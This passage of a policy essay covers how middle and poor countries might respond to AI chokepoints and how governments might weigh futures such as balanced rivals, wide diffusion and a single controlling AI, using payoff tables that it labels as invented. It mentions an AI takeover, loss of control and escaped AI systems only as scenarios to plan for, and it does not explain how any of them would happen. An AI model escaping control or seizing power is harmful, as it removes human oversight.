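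Leicht also favours deals with AI companies, in which a country builds data centres quickly in return for access to every model on sale in the United States. He told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. Such a deal would give the companies a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. But a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have protected any country in June, when Anthropic had to obey the export controls.

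The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this kind of integration would leave Europe more dependent, and in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) she calls it a recipe for further capture by American laboratories. The danger is greatest with data. If German manufacturers let an American company train on their production records, the company might not need the manufacturers afterwards. Machines and materials are safer to trade, because the buyer has to keep buying them.

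After the June withdrawal, Leicht (2026) set out in *The Moonshot* what middle powers would need to build their own frontier model. He argues that if the best AI is decisive and the United States can't be relied on, every strategy short of owning a frontier system is a gamble. The likely members of a coalition to build one are the European Union, Canada and Australia, while Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The United States could draw members away one at a time by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls, so the coalition would have to commit most of its money and talent in advance.

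Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.5% of the three core members' combined output each year, so they could afford it. Chips are a bigger obstacle, because the project would need around three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell class and Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. Members might have to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment just to get started. Leicht doubts that the project will happen.

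Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest case for pooling, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice of technology without trying to be self-sufficient. Other proposals suggest what they might share. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes an EU-led group that would bet on different approaches to AI, including robotics. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends pooling specialised data and the early stages of training, and concentrating on reliable AI for industries that can't tolerate mistakes.

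Pooling of this kind would be useful if the frontier premium stayed small, because a slightly inferior shared model would still be a believable substitute. It wouldn't replace access to the frontier in Chokepoint World. Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers and which supporters often cite, took about thirty years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. Catching up in AI could be harder, because frontier models could help design their own successors.

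### Too dependent and too divided

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can free themselves from dependence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he says smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse. The Spanish version of the column, *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias* (Búsqueda), compares Mistral, the leading European AI company, with Anthropic. Investors recently valued Mistral at about $24 billion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than 60 times as much.

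Europe has also come to rely more on American fossil fuels because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Renewable energy would reduce that reliance, but China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries.

Middle powers also find it hard to present a common position. Rachman's example is that the Europeans want to send representatives of five governments, the European Commission and the European Council to the Ukraine talks. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, and India would dislike being called a middle power. These countries cooperate when the need is clear. Europeans replaced American funding for Ukraine, and Britain, Japan and Italy are building a fighter aircraft together. But neither effort required defying Washington over something it considered vital.

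Middle powers could run out of time even if they unite. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that with fast progress, access to AI will overwhelmingly determine which countries prevail, and that the leader's advantage will only grow once AI does most AI research. If that is right, rapid progress would erode the value of chokepoints fastest, just when middle powers need them most. It may then be sensible for countries facing an immediate military threat to become a superpower's junior partner. Chatham House notes that this offers speed and stability, but leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

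### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The United States and China are each building a group of partners. The American one, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. It aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres, and to reduce what the State Department calls "coercive dependencies". On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) also provides for working groups on proposed subjects including supply chains, security and AI adoption. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories.

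China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It has since grown to 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Beijing presents it as a way to share AI's benefits and give developing countries a say in the rules. It attracts countries with cheap, open technology, while Pax Silica offers the best chips and American investment.

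Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation within about three weeks. It has minerals that the AI industry needs and cheap electricity for data centres, so each side has reasons to court it. According to Business Standard, its government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Indonesia also wants to work with both sides, and Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is considering joining the Chinese organisation.

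They may not be able to do so for long. The State Department has warned that a country can't be a trusted member of Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in a competing project. So far this is only a warning. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and Australia and Singapore both continued talks with Beijing about AI within days of signing the San Francisco text. Washington also can't easily break with Chinese suppliers. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70%.

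How long other countries can stay neutral depends partly on what the two leading countries think they are competing for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that sees AI as a decisive weapon will guard it closely from third countries. One that sees AI mainly as a product will want as many customers as possible, including those who also buy from its rival.

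### Poor countries

Few poor countries control anything that an AI power couldn't get elsewhere. Some have important minerals, and competition between the United States and China gives others a little leverage. Business Standard reports that China has provided grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the main recipients. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that the United States is neglecting the contest over who uses AI. African developers choose models for practical reasons, including price and access, considerations that favour cheap open models over better ones that a foreign government might withdraw.

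Access to a model is only a small part of what poor countries need to catch up. Suppose a rich country's income per person is 20 times a poor country's. If the rich country grows by 2% a year and the poor one by 6%, the poor one catches up in about 78 years. If AI raises the rich country's growth to 10%, the poor country would have to grow by more than 14% a year to catch up in the same time. If it kept growing at 6%, its income per person would rise by 79% in a decade, but the rich country's would go from 20 to 29 times as high.

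Growth above 14% would require poor countries to adopt AI and robots almost as fast as rich ones do. They would need reliable electricity, roads, skilled managers and affordable loans. About 600 million Africans have no electricity at all. An investment boom in rich countries could draw in the world's savings and make loans to poor countries more expensive.

Poor countries could also lose the path to growth that South Korea, China and Vietnam followed. Those countries attracted factories with low wages, exported the products, and used the income and experience to move into more advanced industries. Suppose a clothing worker costs $40,000 a year in a rich country and $2,000 in a poor one. A robot that does the same work for $10,000 a year would replace the worker in the rich country but not the one in the poor country. If robot costs halved every three years, the robot would cost $2,500 a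 year after six years. A company might then prefer a robotic factory near its customers because it would reduce shipping costs and delays.

Low wages therefore give export workers only temporary protection. Low wages also delay automation in the rest of a poor country's economy, because employers there save little by replacing people. Such a country could lose its export jobs before it gained much from AI at home. Office jobs serving customers abroad may disappear sooner than factory jobs, since automating them requires no robots. The Philippines, where call centres and similar businesses employ well over a million people, is especially exposed.

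Other countries would lose bargaining power much more slowly if robots stayed expensive or clumsy. Poor countries with many young workers might gain for a while, because physical work would become relatively more valuable as AI made design and management cheaper. Their governments have reason to build power stations and attract factories before robots improve.

People in poor countries could also become better off without catching up with rich ones. AI might make medicines, solar panels and teaching much cheaper. But a country has to pay for imports with exports, loans or aid. Countries with minerals could export them, though the money might strengthen bad governments, as oil money has. Rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid in 2024, or just over $200 billion. If they became ten times as rich and gave the same share, aid would come to about $400 a year for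 each person in developing countries outside China. That would transform the poorest countries, but it would depend on donors' generosity, and many donors have cut their aid budgets since 2024.

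## How to choose which futures to plan for

A government preparing for advanced AI has a limited budget and few officials who understand the technology, so it can't prepare equally for a dominant state, a balance of power, wide diffusion and an AI takeover. Planning only for the most likely future is often a mistake, because that future may need little preparation, while an unlikely one may be so bad that making it slightly less harmful is worth a lot.

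### A rule for valuing preparation

The value of planning for a future is roughly its probability, times what is at stake in it, times how much preparation changes the outcome. Suppose wide diffusion has a 50% chance, handling it badly would lower human welfare by 20 points on some scale, and preparation would prevent a tenth of that loss. Preparing for it is then worth 1 point. If a takeover by a single AI has a 10% chance and would lower welfare by 200 points, preventing a tenth of that loss is worth 2 points. Planning for the takeover is then twice as valuable, although the takeover is only a fifth as likely.

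The last factor in the rule, how much preparation can achieve, is easy to forget. If an AI system were going to take over within days of its creation whatever anyone did, planning for the takeover would be pointless, however likely it was. This factor also depends on who is preparing and when. The Netherlands can do a lot about its position in the chip supply chain but very little about who commands American military AI. A legislature could probably pass a law today against one official retraining the army's AI, but it might not be able to once somebody had that power.

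The stakes depend on whose welfare counts. An American official might see American dominance as a success, while people in other countries might see it as a disaster.

A planner also has to ask how much others are already doing. If every doubling of effort prevents the same amount of harm, an extra $1 million does almost a hundred times as much good on a problem that gets $10 million a year as on an equally important one that gets $1 billion. This is a reason not to spend public money on things that companies will do anyway. Firms have commercial reasons to adopt AI, and AI companies raise enormous sums to stay ahead of each other. Far fewer people can make money by helping a legislature audit the army's AI. But a small budget isn't always well spent on a neglected problem. For example, an inspection system that covers half of the world's advanced chips may do little good until it covers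 most of the rest.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the government of a leading AI country can pursue only one of three policies: maximise its national lead, invest in verification and treaties, or strengthen domestic checks on power. The numbers are invented. Each entry in the table shows how much better or worse the outcome would be than with no special preparation, so it combines the stakes with the effect of the policy. For example, if a takeover by a single AI would make the outcome 200 points worse and verification would prevent 15% of that loss, the entry for verification is +30.

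| | One dominant state | Balanced rivals | Wide diffusion | Single controlling AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 35% | 35% | 10% | |
| Maximise the national lead | +40 | −10 | +5 | −40 | 2.25 |
| Verification and treaties | +5 | +40 | 0 | +30 | 18 |
| Domestic checks on power | +30 | +10 | +10 | +5 | 13.5 |

A larger lead in AI is useful to a country if one state is going to dominate, since that state might otherwise be a rival. But a larger lead alarms rivals if power stays balanced among states, and racing for it leaves less time to make AI safe. Domestic checks on government help most if the country itself becomes dominant, because no foreign power could then restrain its rulers.

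The expected value is the average result, weighted by probability. For verification, it is 1 + 14 + 0 + 3 = 18. Verification has the highest expected value, followed by domestic checks and then the national lead.

A government that distrusts the probabilities might instead try to minimise its worst regret. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best of the three policies would have achieved there.

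| | One dominant state | Balanced rivals | Wide diffusion | Single controlling AI | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the national lead | 0 | 50 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Verification and treaties | 35 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Domestic checks on power | 10 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 30 |

Domestic checks now come first and verification second. Verification has the higher expected value because it does very well when rivals are balanced, a fairly likely future. Domestic checks have the smaller worst regret because they are never very far from the best choice. If the government could split its money equally between the two policies, and half the money bought half the effect, the expected value would be 15.75 and the worst regret would be 22.5, which is lower than for either policy alone.

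Minimising regret ignores probability, so verification's regret of 35 would count just as much if the chance of a dominant state were one in a thousand. The ranking also depends on which other policies are available. If the government ruled out maximising its lead, the worst regret for verification would fall to 25, while that for domestic checks would stay at 30. Verification would then rank first, even though the dropped policy was the worst of the three. Regret is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a plan than for making the final choice.

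The low ranking of the national lead depends heavily on two entries in the first table. People who favour racing might say that a rival's dominance would be much worse than the table assumes, and that a big lead would give the country time to make its AI safe. If the lead gained 90 points instead of 40 under a dominant state, and gained 20 instead of losing 40 under a single controlling AI, its expected value would be 18.25 and its worst regret 50, making it the best policy by both measures. The example therefore can't show whether racing is wise, but people who disagree about racing should discuss those two claims.

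### How researchers have selected their scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) chose eight futures for their impact instead of their likelihood. They sorted these futures by whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives. They then revised the scenarios after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They did not write a separate scenario in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, because they thought such gains would usually favour one side, but they covered this future partly within other scenarios. Middle powers and poor countries may want a separate scenario for it, since it is one of the futures they have most reason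 to study.

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds. They get these by combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Like the Carnegie Endowment's four worlds for middle powers, these show how the same policy can be right in one future and wrong in another. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would make export controls as tight as officials can enforce. If AI levels off and copying is easy, the same controls might do little to slow China and could even hurt US efforts to spread American systems abroad.

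Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to pick the world they consider most likely and test each policy against it. Policymakers should then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and prefer policies that are reversible or work in several worlds. Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies to watch for signs of which one is emerging. This is good advice, but to decide how much to spend on hedging, a government still has to weigh how likely each world is, how much is at stake and how much preparation would help.

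*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The researchers began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and reduced them to nine that were reasonably independent. Nine yes-or-no factors allow 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with help from 20 outside experts.

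Some of these choices are debatable. The centre left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers than worlds with such misuse. It also didn't treat a decisive strategic advantage as a separate factor, because it thought superintelligence could probably provide one. That sets aside one of the main disagreements about AI and power, although in one ending a nuclear standoff still forces the United States and China to compromise.

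| | Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | Sullivan and Feldman (*Foreign Affairs*) | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for including a future | Large impact | Every combination of three answers | Relevance to decisions |
| Size of the set | 8 scenarios | 8 worlds | 5 scenarios, 10 endings |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes, in "The AGI Coup" | Only as a risk within some worlds | Yes, in "Loss of control" |
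| Domestic tyranny | Only in a scenario where China gains most | No | No, but one ending covers corporate power |
| AI progress levels off | No | Yes, in four worlds | Yes, in "Plateau" |

None of the three sets includes a future in which the leaders of a democracy use AI to escape control by voters and courts, even though all three describe conditions that could lead to it. In one of RAND's scenarios, the US government takes direct control of AI development, but the scenario assumes that officials find suitable safeguards. Sullivan and Feldman consider a highly secret national project without asking who would control its AI. In the arms-race scenario of *The future of AI*, the online version of the Centre for Future Generations' set, only about 200 trusted people know of the American project, but the story leads to a confrontation with China rather than a coup.

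These three scenario sets probably leave out domestic power grabs because they are mainly for governments, which find it easier to discuss foreign enemies than their own possible abuses. An official who tested a plan for a secret national project against these scenarios would learn about its cost, its security and how China might react, but could miss the danger that a few people might use the project to seize power. Some researchers do work on this danger, so the omission doesn't prove that it is neglected, but it does suggest that governments should add their own scenario about it.

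### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can calculate the probability of a future without precedent. Avin (2024) notes that expert predictions tend to be poor because of biases, partial perspectives and hidden feedback, and that disagreement among experts can paralyse their audience. A government that multiplies several guessed probabilities together may get a precise-looking number that means very little.

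A government that refuses to state probabilities still assumes some when it decides how to spend its money. If it spends everything on staying ahead, it is acting as though dominance by one state were quite likely, or as though the stakes in that future were much higher than in others. Writing down rough numbers lets others challenge those assumptions.

The numbers may not have to be accurate either. In the first table, suppose the chance of one dominant state rises and the other three futures become proportionally less likely. Verification has the highest expected value until that chance reaches about 32%. Domestic checks are best from there to about 62%, and maximising the lead is best only above that. A government choosing between verification and maximising its lead therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance of dominance is 15% or 25%, as long as it is confident in the table's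 other entries.

Planners can also do much of their work without probabilities. The UK's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, on the grounds that more data can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Departments can still use them to see where a policy would fail. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a more systematic method called robust decision-making. Analysts test a strategy against a huge number of plausible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and use those conditions to design a better one. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes doing this for AI with thousands of computer-generated scenarios, to find policies that do well in almost all of them.

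A simple version is to set a minimum standard. If the government in the example wanted to gain at least 5 points in every future, only domestic checks would qualify. Verification gains nothing under wide diffusion, and maximising the lead makes two of the futures worse.

Robust planning also relies on changing course as evidence arrives. A government that favoured verification could decide now to move some of its money to domestic checks if the gap between American and Chinese models passed a year and kept growing, because dominance by one state would then be more likely. Agreeing on the signal beforehand makes it harder for officials to explain the evidence away later.

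This approach reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Planners still have to choose which futures to test, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it no chance. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures. That is reasonable for cheap precautions but doesn't help a government divide a large budget. In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis Under Deep Uncertainty*, one contributor accepts that focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but calling a case unrealistic is already a rough judgement of its probability. Robust planning works best when people can agree on which futures are plausible but not on exactly how likely each one is.

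### When vivid stories crowd out dull futures

Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In one of the Centre for Future Generations endings, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of leaders within a day, and rival AI systems then negotiate over the goals of a successor that will rule the world. Readers will probably remember this better than a hospital that takes years to adopt a scheduling system, although such slow adoption is much more likely.

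This can distort spending. Officials who spend a year rehearsing for a robot coup might neglect to train engineers, or to help poor countries build power stations before their export jobs disappear. Neither problem is dramatic, but the second could affect hundreds of millions of people.

One remedy is to include some dull scenarios in the set. The Government Office for Science includes "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, few organisations adopt AI widely, and the economy gains little. Planners should also estimate the chance of a category of events instead of one particular story. The exact sequence with the drones is extremely unlikely, but people could lose control of AI in many other ways, and better monitoring would help against a lot of them.

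An uneventful future can still be unlikely. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, written in 2025, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. AI has instead kept improving and does a growing share of Anthropic's research. Slow adoption across the wider economy is still plausible, but a plan that depended on AI progress levelling off in 2026 would already need revision.

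People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a future because it sounds strange. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He was writing about the attack on Pearl Harbor, which had seemed too odd to take seriously. Planners can help guard against both mistakes by assessing each future's probability separately from its stakes, before anyone turns it into a story.

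### When planning for a race starts one

The rule so far treats each future's probability as fixed, but preparing for a future can make it more likely. Because of the security dilemma, a secret American project meant as a precaution against a Chinese race to superintelligence could set off that race.

In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues suggest that an American government takeover of AI development could make other governments fear being left behind. Sullivan and Feldman accept that American policy can influence whether China races, and think Beijing would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. Pavel and colleagues add in their 2025 report that beliefs about what AGI can do might cause a conflict even if they are wrong.

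In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown it had only a few, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand, and the Soviet Union had matched that number by around 1970. American fears were only one cause of the Soviet build-up, but acting on a false belief didn't make the United States safer for long.

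A planner should therefore count a policy's effect on the probability of each future as well as on its outcome. In the invented example, maximising the lead has an expected value of only 2.25 points. If racing also raised the chance of a takeover from 10% to 15%, and a takeover meant a loss of 200 points, the extra risk would lower the expected value by 10 points, making the policy worse than doing nothing. Verification could instead reduce the risk, since in some race games each country holds back only if it is confident that the other will.

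Governments still need plans, because a rival might really be racing, and a government without a plan would have to improvise in a crisis. Many useful preparations don't threaten other countries. China has little reason to fear that the United States will protect its own power grid, get better at detecting escaped AI systems or stop a single official from retraining the army's AI, but much more reason to fear a secret project that could produce a decisive advantage. Governments can make the harmless preparations now and only plan the more alarming ones, for example by choosing sites for data centres or drafting emergency laws.

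Even an unused plan can cause alarm if it leaks, so officials should write it assuming that their rivals will read it. For example, if the United States plans to speed up unless inspections show that China is holding back, China has a reason to let inspectors in. That reason disappears if the United States plans to race whatever China does, and China may as well race too.
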